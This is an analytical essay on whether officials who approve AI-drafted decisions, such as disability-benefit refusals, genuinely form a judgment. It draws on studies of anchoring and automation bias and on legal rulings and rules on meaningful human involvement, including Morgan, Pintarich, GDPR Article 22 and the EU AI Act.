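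People's contentment would count for more if they knew exactly what the clicking officer does. It would then give a legislature a reason to authorise the arrangement openly, and it would weaken the claim that such an office is insulting to the people it serves. But a claimant who objected could still ask who had judged her case, and the other respondents' contentment would not be an answer.

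## Can a person still form a judgment after seeing the AI's answer?

The file-checking officer reads the system's draft refusal before he opens the claimant's file. He means to judge the claim for himself, and he must still be able to do so if he is to count as having helped form the decision. Seeing the answer early can influence him in several ways, which affect different stages of the decision.

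### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. It mainly affects how people weigh evidence. An officer who sees a score of 31 before he reads the diary may start from 31 and adjust, even though he would have started somewhere else had he read the diary first.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) looked for anchoring among 28 pathology experts, who estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged them again with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

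Researchers often express the influence of advice as a fraction, called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. According to earlier studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, while family doctors who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way.

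Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model based on the same idea and found that the AI's estimate counted almost as much toward the final answer as the expert's own earlier estimate. The AI's estimate counted more under time pressure than without it, but still slightly less than the expert's own.

Moving halfway towards good, independent advice is sensible, and people do it with colleagues. Some of the apparent influence could also arise without anchoring, because an expert who takes a careful second look will tend to move towards the true percentage, and so towards an accurate AI's estimate. Influence becomes a problem when people move just as readily towards bad advice.

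### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. Rosbach and colleagues measured how often experts changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after the AI gave bad advice, and found a rate of about 7%. Studies in other medical fields have found rates between 6% and 11%. Overall, the experts in the Rosbach study performed better with the AI than without it.

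Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had felt confident in their unaided estimates. But confidence during the AI-assisted round was associated with more reliance. An office therefore can't tell whether its officers are thinking for themselves by asking how confident they are, since an officer's confidence may come from seeing that the AI's answer matches his own.

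Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person adopts a wrong output without checking it properly. The first is a failure at the evidence stage, and the second is a failure at the point of commitment. An officer who never looks for the specialist's caveat on page 87, because nothing in the summary points to it, makes an error of omission. If he had the letter open and approved the refusal anyway, he would be making an error of commission.

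The pathology experiment tested only the second kind, because the experts had the whole image in front of them. Evidence about a disability claim is spread over 140 pages, and an officer can miss some of it without ever disagreeing with the system. The 7% rate is reassuring about experts who examine the evidence, but we can't infer much from it about officers who rely on a summary.

### A narrower search

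Someone who already has an answer has less reason to look for more evidence. This affects both the selection of evidence and the options, because the officer can respond to a doubtful claim by postponing the decision and writing to the specialist.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could decline to answer a question when they were unsure. Without AI, they declined 36% of the time in one study and 44% in another. When they could consult an AI, they almost never declined. In a later study, participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. These stakes did not significantly increase their willingness to decline.

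People can reasonably stop saying "I don't know" once they have help, since the help may supply the answer, but the effect also occurred when the advice was wrong. If officers react the same way, the draft letter makes them less likely to write to the specialist, and an officer who would have asked for more detail instead chooses between refusing and awarding. However, the experiments tested how people answer questions, not whether people with real files open fewer documents after seeing a recommendation.

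### Persuasion by a fluent explanation

Many systems now give reasons along with their answers. This is meant to help people check the answers, and it affects how they weigh reasons. The best field evidence on whether it works comes from a competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, had 72 experts and 156 volunteers screen 48 real entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. The screeners decided whether each entry should advance to the next round. Some criteria were objective, so a screener could settle them by checking facts, and others called for personal judgment. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale.

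Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Adding a written rationale made screeners follow the AI 12 points more often on the subjective criteria but made no significant difference on the objective ones. Experts and volunteers responded similarly. The rationales therefore had the most influence on the questions where screeners had the least to check them against, which are also the questions one would most want a person to judge.

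A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially recommendations to reject. They screened better with AI recommendations than without AI, but adding rationales to the recommendations did not improve quality further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. In both versions, rationales made people more compliant without making them more accurate.

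Wright adds that the rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an independent panel of experts would have let through. The panel's judgment is the study's standard of quality, though the panel might also have been wrong about an unusual idea. Still, the paper's explanation that people accepted persuasive text in place of "independent verification" is plausible. Lane and colleagues point out that the model produces its rationale by the same process as its recommendation, so a screener who finds the rationale convincing has learned about as much as the officer who finds that the summary agrees with the score.

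The researchers tracked screeners' mouse movements and found that those who clicked around more when the AI recommended rejection on an objective criterion were more likely to overrule it. This is a hopeful sign because engagement may have helped them find mistakes, but screeners who already doubted the recommendation may also have clicked more to look for grounds to overrule it.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a short table of facts whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and some also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy, but they increased reliance on the model whether it was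 right or wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell good predictions from bad ones.

These participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could discover that the model made mistakes. Benefit officers rarely get such feedback. An officer who wrongly refuses a claim may never find out unless the claimant appeals.

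### Why might transparency increase reliance?

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, propose a reason for these results. When people feel they understand how a system works, they may also come to see it as more competent and as responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes could make them check its answers less.

In one experiment, 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. They made an initial judgment, saw the AI's answer and could then change their minds. About half also saw which features of the car had most influenced the AI. The researchers had tampered with the AI's input so that the AI was right only half the time.

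The main outcome was how often people abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. Among people with similar levels of trust and similar views about responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent did this less often (a coefficient of −0.255). But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both tendencies were associated with abandoning correct answers more often (+0.428 combined). Overall, people who found the AI more transparent tended to give up more correct answers (+0.173, the sum of the two effects).

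This is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks. The researchers randomised only whether people saw an explanation. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, and someone who had followed the AI throughout might say they trusted it because that made sense of what they had done. The simple correlation between seeing an explanation and abandoning correct answers was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. The study better supports a warning about people who *feel* they understand a system, whatever gave them that feeling.

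The finding about responsibility may weaken the case for requiring a signature. Defenders of sign-off say that an officer will take care because he has to answer for the result. But if working with the system leads him to think of the result as the system's, having to answer for it may do little to make him careful.

### Recording a view first

The obvious remedy is to write down a view before looking at the system's, as the assess-first officer does. Researchers call this kind of measure cognitive forcing, because it makes people think when they might otherwise just accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several forcing designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs reduced overreliance compared with showing only a recommendation and an explanation, but people rated the most effective designs worst.

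In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues ran an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists who used an AI to look for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who recorded provisional findings before they saw the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer over the task. Recording a view first therefore made the radiologists more independent, but no better at telling when the AI was right.

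The newer car-price experiment suggests that forming a judgment before seeing the AI's answer offers only limited protection. Every participant did so, yet over twelve cars they gave up an average of one correct answer and corrected an average of only 0.6 mistakes by following the AI, so consulting it left them slightly worse off. However, the AI was a poor adviser, right only half the time, and the experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first. Such a group might have done even worse.

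A first assessment can also make a mistake harder to correct. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, point out that people who commit to a prediction may then be anchored on it when they interpret the AI's. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews research consistent with this. People often discount advice that is far from their first judgment, they accept advice more readily when it matches what they already believe, and those who overestimate their own performance rely too little on an accurate AI. In *Who Goes First?*, the radiologists who had recorded a view were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they and the AI disagreed. However, *Annie, Are You Okay?* also cites work in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they had strongly disagreed with it at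 first.

Suppose the officer who assesses first reads that the claimant walked 200 metres, overlooks the specialist's caveat and writes a provisional refusal. If the system has accounted for the caveat and proposes an award, he may defend his two paragraphs instead of going back to page 87, as he should. If the system has also missed the caveat, the outcome may be worse, because its score will seem to confirm his view independently even though both made the same mistake.

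Even so, if an officer records a mistaken view and then sticks to it, the mistake is his own. He knows why he refused the claim and can tell the claimant, who can then show him what he overlooked. If legitimacy depends on the officer having formed a judgment, recording a view before seeing the AI's answer helps make the decision legitimate, even when it doesn't make it more accurate. This works only if he has read the file, because an officer who writes "refuse" after glancing at the claim form has recorded a guess.

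### Evidence without a recommendation

The AI could also withhold its answer altogether. In what the computer scientist Tim Miller calls evaluative AI, the system sets out evidence for and against each hypothesis but doesn't recommend one. For the disability claim, it might list the diary and the four bad days in seven as evidence that the claimant qualifies, and the 200-metre walk as evidence that she doesn't. The officer would then have to weigh the evidence, because there would be no draft refusal to approve.

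Le, Miller and colleagues compared this approach with more familiar designs in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People who saw evidence for and against made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who got recommendations. They were also slightly more likely to go against the AI when it was right. Taking accuracy and independence together, this result is more encouraging than that of any experiment on written rationales.

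It helps less at the evidence stage. As Holmberg and colleagues note, the person typically plays no part in generating the evidence. If the system never extracted the caveat on page 87, it will be missing from both lists, and two lists may look more complete than a one-page summary did. The officer would be weighing only the evidence the system had selected, much as the hiring manager chose among only 20 of the 400 candidates.

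Holmberg and colleagues also describe a design called a reflection machine, which leaves the analysis to the person and asks questions about it. It might ask the officer how many bad days he counted in an ordinary month, and where he found them. This would leave him more of the work than evaluative AI does. Their paper is conceptual and includes no measurements of how well the design works. They also accept that a high degree of automation may be better where the stakes are low or time is short.

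### Building the analysis together

Most experiments give people a single answer to accept or reject. In a conversation, a person can object, ask for a comparison or change the question, but an AI that can answer objections also has more chances to talk them out of a correct view. According to earlier research summarised in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, conversations can help people rely on an AI more appropriately than a fixed explanation does, but can also lead them to rely on it too much when it is wrong.

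Who starts the conversation probably matters. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues compared an AI that recommended investments with one that responded to the reasons people had already given for their own plans. The second approach fitted better with people's thinking and led to slightly better results, but it took more effort and gave them fewer new ideas. An officer who starts with his own reasons may keep control of the analysis but miss an option that a recommendation would have shown him.

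Working through a decision with an AI doesn't have to be slow. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied 32 professional pilots who had to choose where to divert a flight. They found that support throughout the process helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, and that pilots decided faster when they also got recommendations. But pilots already know how to divert a flight, and a newly trained benefit officer might not use the same support as well.

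*Atria Dawn* describes a project outside the laboratory in which the division of work depended on the kind of decision. The AI proposed most of the methods, though people usually made the final choice. People still did most of the work of setting goals and scope. They chose something the AI had proposed in only 16.9% of those decisions, less than a third as often as for methods.

The developers of the Atria Dawn model collected these figures themselves, from 56 people who worked on it. They had 769 task records and logs of what the agents did, but the paper does not reproduce the questions participants answered about who proposed and who chose. People may prefer to remember making the choice themselves, and the developers have an interest in how their model's contribution looks. Most importantly, the figures don't show whether a participant had considered any other method before the AI proposed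 one. Without that information, we can't tell whether participants chose the AI's method or just went along with it.

Other figures from the project are mixed. Participants reported that 56.5% of the AI's main outputs were substantially revised, usually by the AI after a person had given feedback, so people were doing more than approving. But in a group of 22 participants, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11 to 28.5 in four weeks. The developers concede that each human decision now rests on more work than one person can closely inspect, and worry that people could become reviewers "who can only say 'yes'".

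### Giving reasons for agreeing

If an office asks its officers for reasons only when they depart from the system's recommendation, agreeing takes less work than disagreeing. An officer with sixty letters in his queue can approve one with a click, but has to write a paragraph to overturn it. Asking for reasons in both cases would remove that difference.

Matschak and colleagues recommend a version of this. They would require people to justify accepting an AI's explanation when it leads them to change their first answer, and would remind them that the final decision is theirs, but they tested neither measure. Older work on aviation-style tasks gives the idea some support. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. More recently, a study of diabetes prediction cited in *First Impressions*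 (2026) found that combining explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Guided reflection differs somewhat from writing down reasons, but both make people do more with the explanation than read it.

Writing reasons takes time, and the benefit may disappear if the officer can take them from the screen. A system that drafts a refusal can also draft his reasons for agreeing with it, and those reasons will probably read well. The office would do better to ask for something he can't supply from the summary, such as which page in the file counts most against the refusal and why it didn't change his mind. To answer that, he would have to look for page 87 in the file.

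## What does the law require of the person who decides?

Long before anyone used AI to draft refusals, judges ruled on how much of a decision an official must make himself. The best-known American ruling came from a dispute over the cost of selling cattle in Kansas City.

### The one who decides must hear

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum rates that market agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute let him do so only if, after a "full hearing", he was "of the opinion" that the existing rates were unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory. The agencies brought fifty suits. They claimed that he had not heard or read any of the evidence or considered their arguments, and knew about the case only from private conversations with his staff.

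The trial court struck out these claims, but the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated them in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), because the order would be invalid if an assistant, rather than the Secretary, had heard and considered the evidence. Chief Justice Hughes stated the rule: "The one who decides must hear." According to the order, the Secretary had given the whole record "careful consideration", but the Court would not treat this as conclusive, since officials could then satisfy the statute by "mere assertion". A benefit office makes the same kind of assertion when it states in its letters that a trained officer decided the claim.

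To "hear" the case, the Secretary himself had to "consider and appraise" the evidence that justified his findings. He did not have to sit in the room. An examiner could take the evidence, subordinates could sift and analyse it, and the parties could argue in writing.

The case returned two years later, after the Secretary had testified about what he did. The record contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and over 1,000 pages of statistics. He looked through parts of it to get the general idea, and took home the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument to read. He talked to the officials who had drafted 180 findings for him, then signed the findings with a few changes to the rates. When a lawyer asked whether the order was his independent conclusion, he said it represented his "own independent reactions" to his officials' findings.

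In Morgan v. United States (1938), the Secretary of Agriculture resembled an officer who reads only the summary. The U.S. Supreme Court did not fault him for this and assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough. It struck down his order because the officials who wrote the findings had also argued the government's side, and the market agencies subject to the order saw the findings only when it arrived, too late to answer them.

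The Secretary's summary was also better than the officer's in one respect. He relied partly on the agencies' own briefs, so the people affected by his order had chosen much of what he read. If the benefit claimant had written the one-page summary of her file, she would probably have begun with her bad days.

The Court's objection suggests a remedy for her too, which is that the office could send her the draft refusal before the officer approves it. She would see that it relied on a 200-metre walk and write back about the specialist's caveat, which would give the officer a reason to turn to page 87. It is uncertain how far the 1938 ruling supports this, because the Court was troubled that one side's representatives had written the findings, and a scoring system is not obviously the claimant's opponent.

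The dispute reached the Supreme Court for the fourth time in *United States v. Morgan* (1941). The Secretary had made a new order to settle who should get more than half a million dollars that the trial court was holding. At trial, the agencies' lawyers had questioned him about how he reached his decision, including how thoroughly he had studied the record and what he had discussed with subordinates. The justices held that the trial court should not have allowed this questioning. Justice Frankfurter compared the Secretary to a judge, whom nobody may cross-examine about how she reached her judgment.

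So the official still has a duty to consider the evidence, but the people it protects ordinarily can't question him, which would be the most direct way to find out whether he did. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court allowed such questioning after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. A claimant with an ordinary refusal letter is unlikely to be able to show either. The 1936 rule also applied to a statute that required a full hearing, and the Court described rate-setting under that statute as partly judicial work, so an officer who decides routine claims on paper may owe the claimant less.

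### A letter without a decision

Australian judges have faced the more basic question of whether there is a decision at all if nobody reached a conclusion. *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned a man who owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer spoke to both men and then typed some details into a template. The software produced a letter, which the officer did not read before it went out. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January 2015, and described this as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The office later told him that it had issued the letter in error and that he still owed nearly all the interest.

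All three judges thought Pintarich had read the letter in the natural way. Two of them nevertheless held that the office had never decided to waive the interest. They said such a decision requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer wrongly believed he had no authority to waive so much, and had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax itself. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought a case like this was unlikely to arise often.

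Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the judges should ask whether the office was following its normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. If the officer had dictated a letter and signed a mistyped version without checking it, he would still have made a decision, and Kerr saw no difference when software produced the text. He warned that the majority's approach would let an agency disown a letter by pointing to what its officer had privately thought.

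He also thought the majority's test was increasingly out of date. Government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and at least one Australian statute, on business names, expressly allowed a computer program to decide on an agency's behalf. He expected unintended letters to become more common as people and software shared more of the work.

The majority's test seems to require the officer to commit to a decision but not to take part in forming it. An officer who reads one page and concludes that the claimant should get nothing has gone through a mental process, though a poor one. The officer who clicked through sixty letters hardly reached a conclusion about the claimant, so perhaps her refusal is not a decision and the office still has to consider her claim. But he did mean to refuse, in the sense that he accepted whatever the system had drafted, whereas Pintarich's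 officer never meant to decide about the interest. The Federal Court of Australia did not have to rule on whether such acceptance is enough.

Making a decision's validity depend on an official's thoughts could also harm claimants. Suppose the system drafts an award, an officer clicks to approve it without thinking about the claim, and the claimant moves to a more expensive ground-floor flat. If approving without thinking produces no decision, the office could take the benefit away again and cite its own carelessness as the reason. Kerr's approach would protect her. A legislature that wanted officers to think about claims could avoid the problem by letting only the affected person object that an officer hadn't.

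### When the score is the decision

European law instead restricts decisions according to how much of the process was automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

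In guidelines they revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee click to approve each decision. They still consider a decision solely automated if the employee routinely applies the system's output with no actual influence on the result. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data.

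In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an earlier stage of the process, the calculation of a credit score. Case C-634/21 concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had worked out the score, the agency explained its method only in outline and withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

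The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could explain the score but would not have to, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

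If a low score nearly always leads to refusal, the law treats the score as the decision, even if a loan officer later signs every refusal. By the same reasoning, if the benefit office refuses almost everyone who scores under 50, the score of 31 would be the decision that matters. The comparison isn't exact, because SCHUFA was an outside firm and the Court was partly closing a legal gap between two companies. An office that runs its own model is responsible for both the score and the refusal.

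The ruling also does not cover every human decision that follows a score. If a lender's staff weigh the score against payslips and the applicant's own explanation, and sometimes depart from it, the lender may not be drawing strongly on it. But the Court set no threshold, and how often staff follow a score is an imperfect guide to how they use it. A careful employee would also agree with the score nearly every time if it were nearly always right.

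The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The amendment would replace an individual's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even when a human could have made the decision. Courts would still have to work out what "solely" means. The proposal is separate from the measure that postponed parts of the EU's AI Act.

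### Uber and Ola

Drivers for two ride-hailing companies, Uber and Ola, sued for information about the software that managed them. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. It told the court that its software only flagged suspicious activity, that a specialist team then investigated, and that two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this was real human involvement.

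The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, holding that Uber had not shown that its staff's part in the decisions was much more than "purely symbolic". Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge these employees had, and none of them had spoken to the drivers in person.

In the Ola case, the district court found that Ola's system deducted money from drivers' earnings without human involvement, for trips it classed as invalid. On appeal, Ola also had to disclose information about the fraud scores and earnings profiles it used when allocating work.

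Uber's requirement that two employees agree did not satisfy the appeal judges, because two people can approve a result without considering it just as one person can. The judges wanted to know what the employees were able to contribute, and they expected Uber to supply the evidence. An investigator could study a driver's trip records for hours without phoning him, so the lack of a conversation does not prove that nobody formed a judgment. But it does mean that the driver had no chance to change the investigator's mind, so it is more relevant to the claim that a decision-maker must hear the affected person.

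### What counts as involvement now

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined employers' hiring practices against this definition. Its *Meaningful human involvement* (2026) reports that most employers believed their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated ones.

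The employers usually required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and select people by hand for the next stage. When there were many applications, managers were unlikely to look at those with low scores. The regulator illustrates this with a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated.

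This manager could override every red rating, so the regulator is looking at what she did as well as what she could do. It also looks at each candidate separately, because a human has weighed up the answers of those who get through, while others in the same process may have been rejected on a score alone. The 380 applicants left off the hiring manager's shortlist of 20 would have the same complaint.

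The ICO also says that the people who design and configure a scoring model can't supply the missing involvement, because they do their work long before any candidate applies and so can't alter a specific outcome. But it doesn't require a manager to form a view before she sees the score. In its example of meaningful involvement, a recruiter goes through every score and profile, reads the candidates' responses, has their CVs available, and then decides. She works much like the file-checking officer.

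In 2025, California's privacy agency finalised rules on automated decision-making technology. Businesses already using the technology must comply from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. The second condition is unusually explicit that the person must consider relevant evidence beyond the system's output.

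In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention. The guidance deals mainly with working conditions. An organisation should consider whether its assessors have enough time, knowledge and authority to depart from the system's result, and whether the interface pushes them towards agreeing. These questions are useful because the clicking officer's main problem may be his queue of sixty letters, and giving him more formal authority would not shorten it.

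Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that assess eligibility for public benefits, screen job applicants or score people's creditworthiness. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

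| Rule | What the human must do or be able to do | What the rule looks at |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22, after the SCHUFA judgment | Keep the score from largely settling the result | Formation, judged by how much the score influences the outcome |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A, as the ICO applies it | Consider each case, with authority and competence to alter the result | Formation and power to override |
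| Dutch consultation guidance | Have the time, knowledge and authority to depart from the output | Mainly power to override, and the conditions for using it |
| California's rules | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and be able to change the decision | Formation and power to override |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to understand, disregard, reverse or stop the system | Power to override |

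None of these rules treats the mere presence of a human as sufficient. Article 14 comes closest, because a system can satisfy it even if the person overseeing it never reverses anything. Article 14 is stricter when an organisation uses AI to identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must then normally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, so they must check the evidence as well as have the power to object.

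The four benefit officers show where the rules differ. The clicking officer would fail the British test, and would fail California's if his office were a business, even though the AI system he uses could still be designed to meet Article 14. The summary-reading officer considers whether the refusal is appropriate, which may be enough for the British test, but he doesn't do the analysis of other relevant information that California requires. The file-checking officer should pass every test, and the assess-first officer gains no legal advantage from writing down his view before he looks at the screen.

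The rules do much less about how the question is framed. An officer could pass every test of human involvement and still answer the wrong question about the claimant's walking. Other law may help the claimant, since a court could set aside a refusal because the office misunderstood the statute. But the tests of human involvement would not reveal the mistake unless the officer's review of the evidence happened to expose it.

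### Valid decisions and legitimate ones

Most of these tests use human involvement to determine which set of rules applies to a decision, so they don't give legal support to the claim that a decision is legitimate only if a responsible person helped form it. In the UK, an employer may reject candidates with no meaningful human involvement, provided it applies safeguards such as the chance to contest the result. The ICO says explicitly that this choice belongs to employers.

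When a hiring manager gets meaningfully involved, the decision moves outside the special rules on automated decisions, and the candidate loses the safeguards that come with them. Similarly, a business that involves a human in the way California's definition requires is no longer using the technology the state's rules cover. A candidate might reasonably prefer an automated rejection that she can contest to a human one that she can't. The law is based on the assumption that a manager's attention protects her well enough without those extra rights. The ICO describes this as human involvement working "as its own safeguard".

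The Morgan and Pintarich cases are closer to the question of entitlement because they concern whether an official exercised his power at all. The Secretary of Agriculture could set rates if he was "of the opinion" that the existing ones were unreasonable. The Australian tax commissioner could in most cases waive the interest only if "satisfied" that certain circumstances existed. A legislature that uses such words makes somebody's judgment a condition of the power. This is what the argument from entrustment needed to show. If the benefit statute entitles the claimant to payment when "the officer is satisfied" that she cannot walk 50 metres, an officer who never considered the matter has a legal problem as well as a moral one. If the statute entitles her to payment when she cannot walk 50 metres, the officer's opinion is not a condition of her entitlement.

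Even there, a decision can be legally valid without being legitimate. Under the 1941 ruling, an order that an official had barely considered could stand because nobody was allowed to ask him about it. The order would be hard to challenge, but the people affected would not have received the judgment they were entitled to under the statute. In Pintarich's case, the majority may have been right about the law, but it is hard to see why the tax office was morally entitled to go back on a letter that he and his bank had relied on.

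A legislature could also remove the legal difficulty by passing a law that treats the system's output as the officer's decision. That would provide the democratic authorisation that Stone and Mittelstadt look for, but would not answer Susienka's objection from dignity if the decision were about someone's liberty.

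## Why should participation matter if the decision is accurate and can be appealed?

A legislature might reasonably let the system decide claims by itself because the system makes fewer mistakes than the officers do. The benefit office owes its claimants correct decisions, the same answer for two people with the same symptoms, and an answer before their savings run out. Officers make mistakes, disagree with one another, and are slow. If a 140-page file takes 45 minutes to read, 10,000 claims take 7,500 hours, more than four years' work for one person.

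On this instrumental view, human participation is worth having only when it improves decisions. Supporters of the view don't have to claim that accuracy gives the office its right to decide, because a statute can do that. They object that if participation makes decisions worse, anyone who insists on it is asking sick people to accept worse decisions.

### Do people improve the system's decisions?

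In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, an AI performed alone, and the two performed together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary.

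People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (−0.27). But the combination beat both when people alone did better than the AI (+0.46), and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

In one experiment in the analysis, the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

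Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analyzed 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that writes summaries and letters. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. Results tended to be better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, but the researchers warn that this may reflect other features of those experiments.

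For the newer analysis, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed work, so the models tested are probably well behind what an office could buy now. Stronger models might strengthen the objection, since they would outperform unaided people on more tasks.

Sele and Chugunova found that human involvement can lower accuracy. In their experiment, 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted American pupils' ranks in a maths test from nine facts about each pupil. They could choose recommendations from an algorithm or from another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. When they had to submit the recommendation unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, they chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often, but the average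 error rose from 17.4 percentile points to 18.0.

Participants who could adjust the algorithm's recommendations changed 63% of them, so they were not simply rubber-stamping. Sele and Chugunova found that they were slightly less likely to change a recommendation with a large error (60%) than one with a smaller error (64%), and that they made smaller changes to those with large errors. But participants had the same nine facts as the algorithm, so they probably couldn't tell when a pupil had done far better than those facts suggested. The result is therefore weaker evidence against human oversight when the person has information the model lacks. For example, an officer who opens the claimant's file can find the specialist's caveat on page 87, which the scoring model never received.

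### Three hundred more mistakes

Suppose the office decides 10,000 claims a year. The system alone gets 4% of them wrong, and officers who work through every file with its help get 7% wrong. The office would make 400 wrong decisions a year without the officers and 700 with them. These rates are invented, but the meta-analyses suggest that a system that is more accurate than the officers are on their own could well do better without them.

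What would the officers' participation have to be worth to justify 300 more wrong decisions? Let *h* be the harm that one wrong decision does, and *v* the value to one claimant of having an officer help form the decision. All 10,000 claimants receive *v*, so participation is worth its cost only if

10,000 × *v* ≥ 300 × *h*, which means *v* ≥ 0.03 × *h*

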